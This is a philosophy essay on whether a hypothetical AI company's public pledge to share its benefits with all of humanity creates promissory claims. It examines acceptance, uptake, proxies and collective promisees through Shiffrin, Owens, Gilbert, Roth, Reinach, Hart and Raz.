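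If Tom can promise, he and Maya can stop arguing without agreeing on the merits of moving, because he has given up the right to decide on those merits. She can now hold him to his word or release him, whereas before she had no authority over his decision. A promise can give her this authority even if she still worries that he won't come.

A critic could accept all this and say it only shows that a convention of promising is useful. Shiffrin replies that if decent relationships need promises, people would have a duty to create the convention, and breaking a promise would disrespect the promisee herself. She thinks little of the dispute would then remain.

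### Promises between a company and the world

Shiffrin puts friends and families at the centre of her account, but she does not limit promises to them. She says explicit promises are more common between strangers, who can't rely on the unspoken understandings that friends have. Promises make it safer for strangers to deal with each other and can help a relationship begin. She leaves a fuller account of promises between strangers for another occasion.

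Shiffrin says more about unequal relationships, especially between parents and children. Parents decide most of what happens to a child, and even children with devoted parents ask for promises and remember them. She thinks the children are seeking some acknowledged control over their lives. A parent who promises a trip to a baseball game shares power with the child on that one matter.

The public's relationship with Larkfield partly resembles both cases. Like Maya, the public has a great deal at stake, while Larkfield has an attractive alternative in keeping the money. Without a promise, people can offer the company inducements such as tax breaks, threaten it with boycotts, or plead with it. Like a child's, much of their future may depend on what a stronger party decides. A binding promise would give them some standing in that decision.

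But Shiffrin's argument is that decent relationships can't do without promises. Friends have no good substitute for them, whereas the public can rely on the state to tax a company, regulate it or break it up. These are arguably better ways to manage unequal power than relying on the company's word, because the public still makes the decision. This reply is weaker for people abroad, whose governments may have no way to tax or regulate Larkfield, and it would fail if the company became too powerful for any government to control. In either case, a pledge might be the only commitment people ever receive.

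A pledge would also correct only a small part of the inequality. Tom's promise responds to a worry Maya raised about their shared plan. Larkfield, by contrast, wrote its declaration alone, chose the vague wording and decided which of its advantages to offer. Even if it shared every pound, it would still decide what to build and how quickly. Shiffrin claims only that a promise restores equal standing on one matter, between people who act morally. She admits that a broken promise can leave the promisee more vulnerable than before.

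Shiffrin's argument from friendship doesn't by itself settle whether a company can bind itself to the whole world. People who have the power to promise for the sake of their friendships can use it elsewhere, just as they can use the power to consent, which matters so much between lovers, to let a plumber into the kitchen. Shiffrin notes that people rarely question whether campaign promises are promises, though politicians make them to millions of strangers. She is more doubtful about another of Fried's cases, in which strangers write to a man and promise to have only two children. He has no connection with them or with the size of their family. Larkfield's readers do have a connection with what it has pledged, since each would receive part of it.

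Shiffrin's second argument fits companies better. She thinks it is generally wrong to invite someone's trust and then act inconsistently with the invitation. This doesn't depend on friendship, or on whether the invitation succeeds, just as a lie can be wrong even if nobody believes it. Larkfield invited the world to trust it with enormous power. If it then keeps everything, it has treated the disbeliever in a way that contradicts its invitation to her, even though she never accepted it.

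### Doubts about bare wrongings

Not everyone accepts that people have an interest in authority for its own sake. In *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, Healey (2017) discusses a case from the philosopher Arthur Ripstein. While you are out, a man lets himself into your house without damaging the lock and naps in your bed, wearing a hairnet and lint-free pyjamas. He does no harm, but he clearly wrongs you. Owens would say this is because you have an interest in such a nap counting as a wrong unless you consent to it.

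Healey thinks this explains nothing. He imagines Sally, who says that singing a nursery rhyme would wrong a man on another continent because he has an interest in the singer staying quiet. Until Sally shows how the singing could make his life worse, she has given us no reason to believe her. Owens likewise needs to show that our lives go better when certain acts count as wronging us, and he can't do that just by pointing to the wrongs he wants to explain.

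Owens can partly answer this with the lift home example, since Ana's reluctance to promise suggests that people do care who has authority over them. The example is less helpful for a pledge to humanity. The disbeliever might well care whether she could call Larkfield's conduct a wrong against her. But the person who never hears of the pledge is much like the man on another continent. It is hard to see how his life is better because a company he has never heard of would wrong him by keeping its money.

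Healey argues that we can explain harmless wrongs without Owens's special interests. A contractualist can say that your interests in privacy and autonomy make it reasonable for you to reject a principle that let strangers use your bed. You are therefore entitled to expect people to stay out, and anyone who breaks in wrongs you, even if he does no harm. Similar reasoning might cover promises. People could reasonably reject a principle that let promisors off whenever the promisee had doubts or had nothing to lose. The disbeliever could then have a claim even if authority interests don't exist, much as she could under Encarnacion's revision of Scanlon.

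Healey also objects that Owens has to count two wrongs in ordinary cases, one against the victim's authority and one against her other interests. He finds this implausible for surgery without consent. Counting two wrongs seems less strange for Larkfield. The engineer who worked for half pay has a complaint about her lost earnings and another about the broken promise, while the disbeliever has a complaint only about the broken promise.

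Taylor offers another explanation of bare wrongings. Social practices need fairly simple rules so that people can see whether others are following them. Such rules will sometimes apply where they do nobody any good. In Owens's example, a father who has lost interest in his adult children still ought to keep in touch with them, and Taylor adds that this holds even if the children don't care either. If she is right, the disbeliever's claim depends on whether our practice of promising already covers pledges to humanity. Owens can't easily avoid this question, because he too thinks that the power to promise exists only where a society recognises it. Shiffrin can, because she thinks the power does not depend on convention. Hume's view that it does still has defenders, including Murphy (2025).

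### Promisees who cannot answer

Suppose the reassured hearer dies a year before Larkfield becomes rich. Ben's authority is his ability to insist on his lift or release Ana from giving it, and the hearer can no longer do either with Larkfield's promise. If her authority ended when she died, Larkfield would owe her nothing, and any promisor could escape an obligation by outliving the promisee. This is awkward for the authority view, because many people feel bound by promises they made to someone who has since died.

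A defender could say that the hearer's last decision still counts. She never released the company, and we often respect people's decisions after their deaths, as we do with wills. Or perhaps her heirs inherit her authority. But neither reply fits well with Owens's explanation, since she can no longer decide anything. A third possibility is that breaking the promise wrongs only the living, such as a daughter whom she expected Larkfield to help.

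Albrecht (2018) goes further in *Graveside and Other Asymmetrical Promises*, arguing that a promise made at a graveside can create an obligation directly to someone who can't acknowledge it. People who make such promises consider themselves bound by them. If she is right, we can't tell from a promisee's silence whether the promisor owes her anything. But a mourner usually has a particular person in mind, often someone she knew well, whereas Larkfield has never heard of most of the people it addressed.

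### Who among the six would have authority

On both accounts, the reassured hearer has a claim, provided that Larkfield meant to bind itself. Her claim doesn't depend on her feeling reassured, so the company still owes her a share if she loses faith in it the following week. The disbeliever has the same claim, because she understood that Larkfield was giving its word. The company owes her no less if a journalist persuades her that it will break its word.

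Someone who refuses a promise has no claim under either Owens's or Shiffrin's account. Owens thinks that a promisee has to accept the authority the promise transfers. Shiffrin thinks that he must at least be able to turn it down, and the refuser did turn it down.

It is harder to say whether the pledge gives authority to a person who never hears of it. He could exercise the authority if somebody told him about it, and people sometimes own things without knowing it, such as a house a distant relative has left them. But on Owens's view he can't have accepted authority that nobody told him about, and Shiffrin suggests it may be reasonable to require that a promisee receive and understand the promise.

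The infant can't accept anything, so Owens's account gives her no claim unless a guardian may accept for her. Shiffrin, by contrast, thinks that parents commit themselves at about the time of birth to caring for their child, and that this commitment binds them before the child can fully understand it. Larkfield has no such relationship with the infant and has only included her in "all of humanity".

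The unborn person can't have authority over Larkfield on the day of the declaration, because she doesn't exist yet. She might acquire it later if the declaration is still in force when she is old enough to take it up, but she would then depend on the company leaving the offer open for decades.

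## Whether a promise must be heard or accepted

Apart from the refuser, nobody replied to Larkfield's declaration. On Owens's view, a promisee has to accept a promise, so the public may have no claims under the declaration. Shiffrin thinks it is enough that the promisee could have turned the promise down. Philosophers use the word uptake for whatever a promisee must do or undergo, such as hearing or understanding, for a promise to bind. Acceptance, the promisee's agreement to receive the promise, is a demanding form of uptake. The more uptake promises need, the fewer people can have a claim under a pledge to all of humanity.

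### How acceptance became a requirement

In Roman law a formal promise took the form of question and answer ("Do you promise? I promise"), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so the promisee had asked for the promise before it was made. Medieval and early modern lawyers disagreed about whether a simple unilateral promise, which nobody has answered, binds by itself, and in the sixteenth century the view that it does gained ground again. The Jesuit theologian Leonardus Lessius argued against this view, and Grotius took over his argument. Both held that a right passes to another person only if that person accepts it. Grotius, in a passage that Owens quotes, compared a complete promise to giving away property. The older view survived, however. Salice and Massin (2025), in *So Close and Yet So Far*, point out that Aquinas did not require acceptance, and that Scots law still recognises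 obligations from promises that nobody has accepted.

The comparison with property supports Grotius less than it seems to. A house brings taxes and repairs, so it makes sense that nobody can make you the owner of one without your agreement. Being promised a lift to the station brings hardly any burdens, so this reason for requiring acceptance barely applies.

### Promising as something two people do

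Gilbert's theory requires the most of the promisee. She thinks Ana can't make a promise to Ben by herself, because a promise is a joint commitment of the two of them.

If Ana decides to go for a walk, she commits herself to going, but she can cancel this commitment by changing her mind. Suppose instead that she says "Shall we go for a walk?" and Ben says "Yes, let's." Each has openly expressed readiness to be committed together with the other, and both know it. They now share a single commitment, which neither can cancel alone. Each owes it to the other to act accordingly and can demand that the other do so. For Gilbert, a promise is a joint commitment to a plan that requires the promisor to do something. When Ana offers Ben a lift with the words "I promise" and he says "Thanks", they are jointly committed to endorsing, as a body, the plan that Ana drives him.

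Gilbert thinks this explains why every promise creates some obligation, even a promise to do something wicked, though other duties may outweigh it. It also explains why Ana owes the lift to Ben. If Ana were only breaking a general moral principle, Gilbert argues, anyone would have as much standing as Ben to demand that she comply. Gilbert therefore doubts that Scanlon's Principle F can produce a directed obligation.

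Almost nobody could have a joint commitment with Larkfield. The reassured hearer read the declaration and said nothing. Even if she had said "I accept" to her screen, Larkfield would not have known, and a joint commitment requires both sides to know of the acceptance. A worldwide vote to accept the pledge might be enough, but nobody held one.

People who did accept would also take on duties of their own. If Ben accepts Ana's promise to phone him and then takes his phone off the hook, on Gilbert's view he has breached an obligation to Ana not to make the call impossible. Similarly, someone who accepted Larkfield's pledge and then campaigned to close the company might be wronging it, since closure would prevent it from making the profits it pledged to share. It would be odd if a company could gain a claim against its critics by promising them money.

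Salice and Massin agree that Ben shouldn't obstruct the call, but they attribute this to a general duty not to thwart other people's intentions, which applies to bystanders too and has exceptions. They take most of their objections to Gilbert from Adolf Reinach, a German philosopher who published a theory of promising in 1913. They think a promise is the act of the promisor alone. They imagine a demon who will kill the first person to make a promise. Sam shouts "I promise never to forget you Laura!", and it would be absurd for the demon to kill both Sam and Laura.

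Salice and Massin also object to Gilbert's account of release. If a promise commits both parties, it seems that one of them can't end it alone. Gilbert imagines that Joe has promised to return Jane's book on Tuesday. Jane tells him to keep it, but he insists on returning it because he promised. Gilbert thinks it is at best unclear whether Jane can declare the promise over. Salice and Massin reply that she can, and that doing so ends Joe's obligation to return the book without forbidding him to return it.

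### Acceptance as an intention

Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, treats promising as something the promisor does alone, but argues that she normally has no obligation to the promisee until he accepts. A promise may be unwelcome because the promisee does not want to have to decide whether to release the promisor, or dislikes the idea of her acting on his behalf.

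Roth doesn't think it is enough for the promisee to want what the promisor offers, because people can have conflicting desires. Someone may want a puppy because it is cute but not want the responsibility. Or an old friend may promise to visit you in May when you would have preferred later in the summer, and you began to want a May visit only because he promised one. He can't tell from your preferences whether he has to come, but he knows once you accept.

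According to Roth, to accept Ana's promise Ben must intend that she drive him, and must communicate this intention to her. Roth argues that accepting a promise is a lot like intending, although it sounds strange to intend somebody else's action. Both settle what is going to happen, so people can plan around it. It is irrational to accept two promises if you know the promisors can't both keep them, just as it is irrational to intend two things that can't both happen. Roth's theory also explains why Ben's complaint differs from Carl's if Ana stays at home. She ignored Ben's decision, not Carl's, even if Carl overheard the promise and confidently expected her to go.

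Roth adds that his theory can help defend Scanlon if we also assume that people can't intend something without believing that it will happen. On that assumption, the disbeliever can't accept Larkfield's promise, even if she writes to the company to say that she accepts, because she lacks the necessary intention.

*Two Problems for Accepting as Intending* (Sharadin 2017) argues that Roth's theory wrongly gives promisees a reason to help carry out what they were promised. If Cyril promises to make Salah breakfast and Salah accepts, then on Roth's theory Salah intends that Cyril make breakfast. People have some reason to do what helps bring about what they intend, so Salah would have a reason to slice the bread. But Salah could fairly complain that Cyril had promised to do it. Sharadin thinks that accepting a promise is a way of handing a job over to someone else.

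The theory also seems to give Cyril a reason to promise everyone else in the house that he will make Salah breakfast, because each person who accepts will then have a reason to help him. Larkfield's declaration would be the same strategy on the largest possible scale, since everyone who accepted it would have a reason to help Larkfield make money. Roth says that the promisor normally takes responsibility for whatever needs doing, so the promisee usually has nothing to do. Still, Sharadin's cases suggest that people can accept a promise without making its performance one of their own projects.

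Roth allows that a politician who makes a promise to the electorate may have to keep it even though the voters have not accepted it, but he doubts that she would owe this to them. If Larkfield is in the same position, it ought to share its wealth, but it would wrong no one in particular by keeping everything.

### Agreeing, or at least not refusing

Owens requires acceptance but not Roth's special intention, so a promisee can accept a promise while doubting that the promisor will perform. But if reading a declaration without protest does not count as accepting it, then on Owens's view even the reassured hearer has no claim until she does something more.

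Stephen Darwall, an American moral philosopher, requires slightly less. He treats promising as a transaction between people who recognise each other's standing to make claims, so the promisee must accept the promise or at least not reject it. Räty's (2024) argument about consent supports a stricter view where personal relationships are at stake. Räty argues that consent can change a relationship, so the recipient must "cosign" some acts of consent. A promise between friends can also change a relationship. But Larkfield's readers were strangers to the company before the declaration and still are, so the argument gives little reason to require their acceptance.

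Shiffrin doubts that acceptance is necessary even between friends. People have an interest in not being owed something against their will, but she thinks a right to reject the promise or waive its performance protects that interest well enough, provided that using the right imposes little burden. She explains the appeal of requiring acceptance by pointing out that some promises are conditional on it. A promisor may mean "I will do this if you accept", in which case the promisor owes nothing until the promisee accepts, but it doesn't follow that every promise has this condition.

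Roth raises several objections to Shiffrin's view. A promisee who puts off replying can't assume that the promise is still in force when she decides she wants it. Some promises are such inappropriate overtures that answering them would be beneath her. She might also receive so many promises that she couldn't keep track of which to reject. These are good reasons not to treat silence as consent to a relationship. They have less force when the promise is a pledge of money to everyone, since failing to reject it does a person little harm. As long as Larkfield leaves the declaration on its website, someone who is slow to reply can check whether it still stands.

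### Reinach's case against acceptance

Salice and Massin, following Reinach, distinguish four things that we might call acceptance. When Ana promises Ben something, he may inwardly say yes. He may show this without meaning to, for instance by nodding. He may tell somebody that he is happy with the promise. Or he may perform the act of accepting it, as people do with a contract when they say "I hereby accept the terms". The last two are easy to confuse, but Ben can tell anyone, as often as he likes and in any tense, whereas he can accept only once, in the present tense, and only by addressing Ana.

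They argue that Ana's obligation can't depend on what happens privately in Ben's mind, or on a nod that merely reveals it. If Ben tells Carl that he is pleased, this changes nothing between Ben and Ana. Accepting does matter for conditional promises, including many that don't mention a condition, such as an offer to look after someone's children for three days. Other promises have no such condition. Laura, who struggles to keep to her running schedule, tells her flatmate Sam, "I promise to go for a run at 5 pm." Sam carries on washing up and says nothing. Salice and Massin think he now has a claim, though it is of no practical use to him until he needs her room for an online meeting at five and can demand that she go.

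A defender of acceptance could reply that Laura only announced a resolution in front of a witness, or that Sam accepts her promise when he makes his demand. It is harder to explain away Raz's case, quoted by Salice and Massin, in which someone promises a hospital patient that he will visit tomorrow and the patient shows no reaction. It seems clear that the visitor has to come. If so, a promise can bind without acceptance, and Larkfield is not freed from its pledge by the silence of those who read it.

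Salice and Massin suspect that philosophers require acceptance to protect people from promises they don't want, such as a promise of company shares that carry liabilities. They think this worry is misplaced because the promisee can always release the promisor. But releasing someone from a promise is not quite the same as refusing it. Fried, whom they quote, insisted that people must be able to refuse "not just the benefit but the promise of the benefit". If the refuser's only protection is release, then Larkfield had an obligation to him from the moment he read the declaration until he sent his letter. If the company had broken its word that week, it would have wronged him, and he would have had the small burden, which he never agreed to, of deciding whether to forgive a company he wanted nothing to do with.

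Releasing a promisor also doesn't forbid them to go ahead. OpenAI's leaders want every individual on Earth to have a personal AGI, and some people would surely rather not have one. Even if OpenAI had promised this, someone who rejected the promise or released the company from it would not be forbidding the company to send her one, just as Jane doesn't forbid Joe to return the book when she releases him. Any protection people have against unwanted gifts comes from their ordinary rights over their homes and lives.

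Neither the person who never hears of the pledge nor the infant can release Larkfield. Requiring acceptance would protect them by keeping them from becoming promisees, but people don't usually need protection from having a claim to part of a fortune. So Salice and Massin's reply is good enough for pledges that offer people benefits and require nothing of them. If Larkfield had instead pledged to manage everyone's savings, we should read the pledge as conditional, like the offer to look after the children.

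### Being heard

Reinach thought that a promise has to be heard. He classed promising with commanding, requesting and asking as a social act, which one person addresses to another and which must reach the addressee. He compared an unheard command to a spear that falls to the ground without hitting its target. The addressee has to become aware of the act, but she can do so by reading about it as well as by listening.

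This requirement suits a public declaration quite well. Carl can overhear Ana's promise to Ben without becoming a promisee, but a promise to all of humanity is addressed to everyone, so a farmer who learns of Larkfield's declaration from his neighbour has heard a promise made to him.

Since J. L. Austin's work on what people do with words, philosophers have debated whether acts such as promising require uptake (Fisher, Francis and Townsend 2023, *An empirical investigation of intuitions about uptake*). They also disagree about whether consent requires it. Most who write about the ethics of consent think it doesn't, according to *Consent, uptake, and wronging*, which defends the minority view. *Why We Should Reject the Uptake Condition* argues that a public commitment can be enough for consent. For example, if a landowner puts up a sign allowing walkers to cross her field, a walker who doesn't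 notice it arguably does her no wrong by crossing.

In one respect, promises need uptake less than consent does. Consent changes what the recipient may do, and he can't be guided by it unless he knows about it, whereas a promise changes what the promisor must do, and she already knows about it. But a promisee who has never heard of a promise can't demand performance, grant release or forgive a breach.

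If promises need no uptake, everyone alive has a claim on Larkfield from the day of the declaration. The company would still have had to publish it, because promising seems to require people to communicate their will, as Chang (2020) observes in *Do We Have Normative Powers*. If the directors had locked the text in a safe, they would only have made a resolution. But perhaps publishing it is enough, even if it doesn't reach everyone. Suppose a traveller tells someone in a remote village about the declaration a year after Larkfield has broken it. The villager might well say, "They promised me a share, and they cheated me." If this complaint makes sense, a promise can bind before the promisee hears it.

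### Uptake that comes late

The philosopher Hallie Liberto describes three kinds of case in which obligations seem to arise before anyone has received or accepted the promise. Sometimes the promisee receives or accepts it after a delay. Suppose Ana writes to her brother abroad, promising not to sell their late mother's piano, and the letter takes a week to arrive. If she sells the piano the day after posting the letter, she seems to have broken her promise. Sometimes the promisee can't respond, as when a man promises his unconscious sister that he will look after her son. And sometimes nobody yet fits the description of the promisee. A retiring teacher might promise whoever succeeds her that she will leave her lesson notes in the cupboard. If she burns them before the school has appointed anyone, the teacher it later appoints seems to have a complaint.

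Liberto proposes that uptake can have a "backward reach". When Ana's brother reads the letter, his uptake also counts for the week the letter was in the post. Philosophers could then keep requiring uptake without denying that Ana wronged him by selling the piano.

The unborn person is in much the same position as the new teacher, since Larkfield addressed whoever turns out to belong to humanity. If she reads the declaration at twenty and takes it up, her uptake might count from the day Larkfield published it. Larkfield would then have wronged her if it had squandered the whole fortune before she was born.

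Uptake presumably has a time limit. Otherwise the disbeliever could ignore the declaration for decades and accept it only after Larkfield had broken it, to acquire a grievance. Roth thinks a promisor should be ready to perform until she could reasonably have expected to hear that the promisee had accepted, though he suspects she doesn't owe this readiness to the promisee. This period might be a few weeks for a letter, but it could be many decades for a declaration to future people, unless Larkfield set a deadline.

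Under Liberto's proposal, a person who never hears the promise, such as an infant who dies at the age of two, has no claim, because uptake that never happens can't take effect retroactively. Larkfield could therefore treat two babies identically and wrong only the one who lived long enough to read its promise.

### Accepting on someone else's behalf

An infant might not have to wait if somebody else can accept for her. Albrecht, who defends graveside promises, starts from theories that require the promisee's consent and extends them to promises by proxy. She concludes that a promisor can bind himself to someone who is absent if he is responsible for how that person develops, both morally and as an individual. This would allow a father to promise his newborn daughter that he will always tell her the truth. Because he is responsible for how she grows up, he can both make the promise and accept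 it on her behalf.

Larkfield is not responsible for the infant in this way. If its AI taught her to read and kept her company after school, Larkfield would have some responsibility for how she turned out, but that would not entitle it to speak for her. It would also have a conflict of interest. Someone who can accept a promise for another person can presumably release the promisor too, so Larkfield could accept its own promise and then release itself. A father could do the same, but we expect him to put his daughter first. OpenAI's 2018 Charter implied that the company would put humanity first when it described its duty to humanity as fiduciary, but calling itself a fiduciary doesn't give a company a parent's place in someone's life.

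A government comes closer, since it runs schools and appoints guardians for orphans. But it is not responsible for the moral and personal development of adults, and many people would be alarmed if it tried to be. So on Albrecht's view, a government that made a pledge to its citizens could not accept it for them.

If a company makes the pledge, however, a government might accept it on its citizens' behalf, as a lawyer accepts an offer for a client. This would help the person who never hears of the pledge, provided he has a government that can fairly claim to represent him. Parents are more obvious proxies for infants, because they routinely accept gifts for them. Nobody yet has this role for a person who will be born in thirty years.

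### Silence and the chance to refuse

Most adults who hear about a pledge like Larkfield's do nothing in response. Silence can count as agreement. If the chair of a committee asks whether anyone objects to a date and nobody speaks, the members have agreed to it, because they heard the question, could easily have objected and knew how the chair would take their silence. But Larkfield didn't ask its readers anything, and they had no reason to think that saying nothing would mean yes. The disbeliever kept quiet because people don't normally reply to advertisements.

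Roth also thinks that implicit acceptance requires more than not refusing. He counts a promise as implicitly accepted when the promisee asked for it. If ten million people had signed a petition calling on Larkfield to share its wealth, and the company had issued the declaration in response, they would have accepted it in advance. A company that gives in to public pressure might therefore owe something to more people than a company that makes the same pledge unprompted.

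Silence shows that a person hasn't refused, but on Shiffrin's view this matters only if refusing was easy. It was easy for someone with an internet connection, who only had to send a message. It would have been harder for someone who could not write to the company in a language it understood, and someone who never heard of the pledge had no opportunity at all. Larkfield could have made refusing easier by setting up a web page for refusals, which would also have strengthened the claims of everyone who chose not to use it.

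Refusing the benefits may be much harder. If Larkfield spent its wealth on cleaner air, the refuser would breathe it whatever he had written. But he could still decline to be a promisee, and Shiffrin's requirement protects only that choice. Her requirement is probably the most plausible one for a pledge of this kind, since it gives the stone-faced patient a claim without forcing one on the refuser. Even Fried, who wanted people to be able to refuse, was uneasy about insisting on acceptance when a promise is clear and the promisee is obviously delighted.

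The table below shows who would have a claim just after the declaration, when the refuser has sent his letter and everyone else is silent. It leaves out the retroactive effect in Liberto's account, which could later change some answers from no to yes.

| What a promise needs | Reassured hearer | Disbeliever | Refuser | Person who never hears | Infant | Unborn person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
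| Joint commitment (Gilbert) | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| An intention that the promisor perform (Roth) | Not until she tells Larkfield | No, if intending requires believing | No | No | No | No |
| Acceptance (Owens) | Only if silence can be acceptance | Only if silence can be acceptance | No | No | Only through a guardian | Not yet |
| Acceptance, or at least no rejection (Darwall) | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only through a guardian | Not yet |
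| An easy chance to refuse (Shiffrin) | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if a guardian could refuse | Not yet |
| Being heard (Reinach) | Yes | Yes | Not since his letter | No | Not yet | Not yet |
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Not since his letter | Yes | Yes | Perhaps from birth |

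## Who would hold the claim if the promisee is humanity

Larkfield wrote, "We commit to share the benefits of our AI with all of humanity." In that sentence, humanity receives the benefits, but Larkfield did not say to whom it was making the commitment. Even people who think a promise needs no acceptance have to identify the promisee, because only the promisee has a claim.

We can read the declaration in at least three ways. On the individual reading, Larkfield promised each person separately, so there are about eight billion promisees. On the collective reading, it made one promise to humanity as a body, and humanity holds the only claim. On the beneficiary reading, it made the promise to somebody else, such as a government or its donors, and humanity merely benefits if Larkfield keeps it.

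### A promise about someone else

The beneficiary reading relies on a case from the essay in which Hart described the promisee's temporary authority. In the essay's French translation, *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?*, Hart (1955) imagines that X promises Y, in return for a favour, to look after Y's elderly mother while Y is away. X owes the care to Y, even though the mother receives it and may come to physical harm if X neglects her. If X breaks his promise, the person he wrongs is Y, and only Y can release him.

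Hart thinks we find out who benefits from a duty by asking what will happen if nobody performs it, and who has the right by looking back at the transaction or relationship that produced the duty. Y has the right because he, unlike his mother, took part in the transaction. Hart pictures an obligation as a chain that binds one person while another holds the free end and can use it as he chooses.

Benefiting can't be enough to give someone a right, according to Pomona College's course notes on the essay, because Y's mother benefits and still has no right. This is their reply to the objection that Y benefits too, since he presumably wants his mother to be safe. Benefiting may not be necessary either, because Y might be worse off if X looks after his mother and still be entitled to insist on it.

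X still has the same duty as everyone else not to harm the mother. If he takes charge of her and then leaves her without food, she can complain that he endangered her. But that complaint is about what he did to her, and she could make it against a carer who had made no promise.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) fits the beneficiary reading much better than Larkfield's declaration does. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia recently signed it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the Accord's four layers of checks for developers of the most advanced models: internal controls, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The Accord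 creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves room for later laws.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding". If he is right, the companies presumably owe it to somebody to carry it out. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) quotes the agreement's stated aim of building a positive future "for the American people and the world". But an aim doesn't identify a promisee. X could say that he is staying at the house for the sake of Y's mother without having promised her anything.

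On Hart's approach, we should look at the transaction, which took place between the president and six executives at the White House. The most likely promisees are therefore the US government and the companies, which may have made promises to one another.

If the companies promised only one another, they could all agree to drop the audits, and nobody else could complain of a broken promise. If they promised the US government, a later president could release them. Either way, a shopkeeper in Kenya is in the same position as Y's mother. The Accord may well make the shopkeeper safer, but she could not hold the companies to it or release them from it.

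Americans may be in a better position. Raz (1988), in *The Nature of Rights*, points out that some people hold rights as agents of others. A company director, for example, has certain rights as a director that reflect the company's interests rather than the director's own. If Trump accepted the companies' commitment on behalf of the American people, the American people are the promisee, though they would have to act through their government. Trump had no comparable authority to accept it for the Kenyan shopkeeper.

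The companies may also have been promising the public. They wrote that they should develop AI in a way that "builds trust with customers and the public", and Trump published the text on social media. Publishing a promise doesn't by itself make its readers promisees, just as marrying in front of guests doesn't give the guests a claim to the couple's fidelity. But under Scanlon's Principle F, it matters less who signed. If the companies were deliberately reassuring worried members of the public, and the principle's other conditions hold, they may owe those people the audits.

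Larkfield addressed its declaration to the whole world, in every major language. Unless it had also made the same commitment privately to a government or a donor, there was no separate promisee. The declaration therefore does not fit the beneficiary reading, in which humanity benefits from a promise made to someone else, and the claim belongs to individuals, to humanity as a body or to no one.

### Interests, choices and demands

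Philosophers disagree about what it takes to be the person who is owed a duty. According to Hart's will theory, also called choice theory, a person has a right if she controls someone else's duty, so that she can insist on it or waive it. If X promises Y to look after Y's mother, Y has this control and his mother does not.

The main alternative is the interest theory. According to Raz, someone has a right if and only if he is capable of having rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of his well-being is a sufficient reason for holding another person to be under a duty. Raz thinks promises serve our interest in forming voluntary special bonds with other people. Each of us therefore has some interest in having promises made to us kept, even when we no longer care about what was promised, or when it would harm us. The mother has much more at stake than Y, but she doesn't have this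 interest in X's promise because he didn't make it to her. She could still have a right against X for another reason, for instance because she has come to depend on him.

If Larkfield made a promise to the disbeliever, she has the interest that Raz describes, whether or not she needs the money. It is harder to see her bond with Larkfield as special, since the company would have the same bond with everyone else alive. Raz could reply that it is special because Larkfield took it on voluntarily and no other company did. That seems right, but the bond is still much thinner than a friendship or even a contract, so we have less reason to think that it matters to her.

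A third approach, which Gilbert takes in *Rights and Demands* (2018), defines a claim as the standing to demand an action as one's own due. On her view, joint commitments give people this standing, so Y can make demands of X but Y's mother can't. Almost nobody has a joint commitment with Larkfield, so almost nobody would have the standing to demand anything of it.

The theories disagree most about people who can't speak for themselves. Hart thought it clearer to say that mistreating a baby is wrong than to say that the baby has a right against it. He drew a comparison with the Ten Commandments. Almost everyone benefits when people obey them, but he thought it would be surprising to say that they give each of us a right to our neighbours' obedience, since people are usually thought to owe that obedience to God. Many readers will find this easier to accept about the commandments than about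 babies. Hart later acknowledged limitations in his theory, according to Pomona College's *Hart on Rights*. On Raz's theory, a baby can have rights because its well-being matters for its own sake.

The philosopher Gopal Sreenivasan has proposed a hybrid of the two theories. Roughly, a duty is owed to the person whose degree of control over it is designed to suit her own interests. An adult is usually better off if she can waive what others owe her, but an infant is better off without that power, so an infant can have a claim that she cannot waive. On this view, the infant whom Larkfield included in its declaration could have a claim, but only if Larkfield can make her a promise.

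### Humanity as a single promisee

The collective reading avoids several of the problems with uptake. If humanity is the promisee, Larkfield doesn't have to reach the person who never hears of the pledge, just as a donor can make a promise to a university without telling every student. The infant is already part of humanity, and the unborn person will be. However, none of the six would have a claim of their own. The refuser's letter would also have no effect, in the same way that one member of a club can't turn down a donor's money on the club's behalf.

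An example from Raz helps separate the collective reading from the individual one. Suppose someone owns every house in a street. If they bought the houses one at a time, they own the street because they own the houses. If they inherited the whole street, they own each house because they own the street. Similarly, if Larkfield made a promise to each person, "humanity has a claim" only sums up billions of separate claims. If it made a promise to humanity, any individual's entitlement has to come from humanity's, and there may be no individual entitlements, just as a university can spend a donation on a library and give its students no money.

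Larkfield could therefore keep a promise to humanity in ways that would break a promise to each person. It might spend everything on defending the Earth against asteroids, or on ending poverty in the twenty poorest countries. Humanity would arguably have received its share, but a poor family in the twenty-first poorest country would have received very little.

It is doubtful, though, that humanity can be a promisee. Raz accepts that states, companies and groups can have rights, and he mentions the common belief that nations have a right to govern themselves. He thinks that whatever explains how companies and other "artificial persons" can act and have duties also explains how they can have rights. But unlike a company, humanity has no directors or rules for reaching decisions. Larkfield could survey people about whether humanity would prefer money or medicine, but nobody could answer on humanity's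 behalf.

Gilbert's account leads to the same result. Members of a large group can make a joint commitment without knowing each other personally, but they still have to express their readiness to be committed. Humanity includes hundreds of millions of small children, as well as people who have never considered whether they want to be committed to anything with everyone else on Earth.

An unorganised group sometimes seems to have a claim, but this can be explained by claims its members hold individually. Suppose a train breaks down in the countryside and the conductor promises the passengers a bus, which never comes. They can rightly complain that the conductor promised them a bus, although they have no leader and have never voted on anything. Now suppose friends collect all the passengers except one old man, and the others tell the conductor not to bother with the bus. The old man can still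 insist on it. This would be puzzling if the passengers had held a single claim as a group, since nearly all of them had given it up. It is simpler to say that the conductor made a promise to each passenger.

The interest theory makes it easier for unorganised groups to hold rights. In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz allows that a group can have a right to a public good if its members' interests in it are together enough to justify a duty, even though no single member's interest would be. A town might have a right to clean air without doing anything to acquire it. Perhaps humanity has the same kind of right against anyone using AI to seize power over everyone else.

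But this would not make humanity a promisee. A right based on the importance of avoiding tyranny would bind every AI developer, including those that never made a pledge. Raz also says that a promisee can always release the promisor by waiving his right, and nobody can do this for humanity. So humanity might have rights against Larkfield, but it is hard to see how it could have a promissory one.

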